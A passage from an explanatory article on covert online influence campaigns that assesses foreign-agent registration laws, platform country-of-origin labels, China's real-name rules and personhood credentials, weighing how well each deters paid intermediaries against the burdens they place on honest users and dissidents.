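The word "wilful" protects intermediaries who did not know, which gives sponsors a reason to keep them ignorant. The sponsors are usually abroad, like the two RT employees in the Tenet case. American enforcement has also weakened since that indictment. In February 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi told prosecutors to bring criminal charges under the act only for conduct resembling traditional espionage, and otherwise to rely on civil enforcement and guidance. Secretly paying for political videos may not meet that test.

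Registration can also leave the audience uninformed. A co-owner of the firm behind Israel's influencer campaign registered, but the filings did not name the influencers.

Foreign-agent laws can do serious harm when governments use them against critics. Russia's law dates from 2012, and since 2022 the authorities have been able to designate people for being under "foreign influence" even if they receive no foreign money. Those designated must attach the foreign-agent label to whatever they publish. The European Court of Human Rights ruled against the law in 2022. Georgia's government passed its own act in 2025 and presented it as a copy of the American one. A law that applies only when a foreign sponsor pays for and directs a particular message burdens far fewer people than one that applies to anyone with a foreign grant, and many exiled newsrooms depend on such grants.

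### Where is the account?

Platforms can disclose some facts about an account without asking its owner. Since 2018, Facebook has shown the main countries of the people who manage a Page, along with the Page's former names. In November 2025, X added a panel that shows the country or region where an account appears to be based. Within hours, users found accounts that posed as American patriots but seemed to operate from Eastern Europe, Nigeria or South Asia.

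These labels make the simplest deception harder. The list of former names may also help, because the Russian network aimed at Hungary renamed its dormant Pages just before its campaign. But the labels rely on signals such as internet addresses, and several networks that Meta removed already used proxies to appear local. X admitted that some of its labels were wrong, particularly for older accounts.

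When an operation uses paid intermediaries, X's country label can be accurate without revealing who is behind the posts. The freelancers who worked for probable Russian clients were in Mali, Nigeria and South Africa, so the label would have shown their real locations. In the United States, The New York Times found a woman in videos that urged votes for a Senate candidate and complained about the cost of living "here in Michigan". Corporate records showed that she lived in Kansas City, Missouri. X's label would have correctly placed her in the United States, but it would not have shown that she lived outside Michigan.

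These rules put honest users at greater risk than a sponsor who ignores them, who risks little beyond losing accounts. In Iran, for example, the government blocks X, so most Iranians reach it through a virtual private network (VPN) and appear to be in another country. Some of the accounts that X labelled as Iranian belonged to officials and journalists with special, unfiltered access. A reader who trusted the labels would have mistaken the officials for ordinary Iranians and the ordinary Iranians for foreigners. The label also removes one layer of protection for dissidents whose connection reveals their real country, although X lets users in some countries show a wider region instead.

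China has gone further. Its main platforms have displayed each user's province or country since 2022, and in 2023 they began requiring large accounts on subjects such as politics and finance to display their owners' real names. A law requiring real names would make covert sponsorship harder, but would also end anonymous criticism from anyone with a large following.

### Proof that someone is a person

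Personhood credentials try to limit fake accounts without exposing names. They work roughly like this:

1. An issuer, such as a government or a company, checks that an applicant is a real person who does not already have a credential. World, a project that Sam Altman co-founded, does this by scanning the person's iris.
2. The applicant's phone stores a secret key that the issuer has approved.
3. When a website asks for proof, the phone produces a mathematical proof that it holds an approved key, without revealing which one.
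4. The phone also generates a code that is always the same for that person on that website, and different on every other website. The website can use it to limit how many accounts each person opens, but it cannot learn the person's name or follow them elsewhere.

These credentials would seriously hinder some operations. Meta removed 1,259 Facebook and Instagram accounts belonging to the Israeli for-hire network. If each account had needed a different person's credential, the operators would have had to recruit 1,259 people. At the $170 a month that the Moldovan network promised its recruits, that would have cost about $214,000 a month, while the Israeli network spent about $100 in total on ads. The real price would be much lower, because lending a credential takes less effort than writing posts, and a market in borrowed credentials would surely develop. Operators would still face an expense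 they can avoid today, and each person they recruited would be a possible witness.

Account limits would burden some honest users. Many people keep a second account for a support group or a part of life they hide from their family, and a limit of one would take it away. A higher limit would let operators open several accounts with each borrowed credential. People also have to trust whoever issues the credentials. If a government is the only issuer, it can refuse its critics, and a refugee without papers may not qualify anywhere.

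The credential would change almost nothing for operations that pay real people. The African freelancers, Tenet's commentators and the 87 creators whom The New York Times linked to both SideShift and campaign posts in three states would all have qualified for one. The credential proves that a person holds the account but contains no information about that person's employer, and its holder can still paste in a client's text or let an AI agent do the posting.
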